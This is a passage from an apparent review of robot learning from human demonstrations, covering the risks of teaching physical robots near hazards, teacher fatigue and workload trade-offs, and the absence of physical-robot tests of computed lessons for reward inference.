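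Simulations also leave out danger. To give a physical robot last-moment emergency stops like those in Larian and colleagues' lava world, a teacher would have to let it come close to a real hazard and stop it in time. Comparing routes on a screen avoids that risk, but the teacher then has to judge a drawing of the route instead of the robot's actual movement.

Tired or confused teachers also give worse demonstrations, according to Dallas and colleagues. Their review describes a trade-off in systems that combine several ways of learning. Showing the teacher separate stages, such as demonstrations followed by questions, helps her understand how the robot learns but gives her more to do. Hiding the stages makes teaching easier, but she then has less idea of what the robot knows. This could increase teacher-model drift and lead her to waste later lessons.

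Researchers have tried parts of this work on physical robots. Cakmak and Thomaz's humanoid learned a yes-or-no rule, while Sena and Howard's robot arm and the robots in *CUPID* and *Quality over Quantity* copied movements. Bıyık and colleagues' robot learned a reward, but it did so by choosing its own questions. None of these experiments tested whether a physical robot that infers rewards learns more from a computed lesson than from someone doing the task well.
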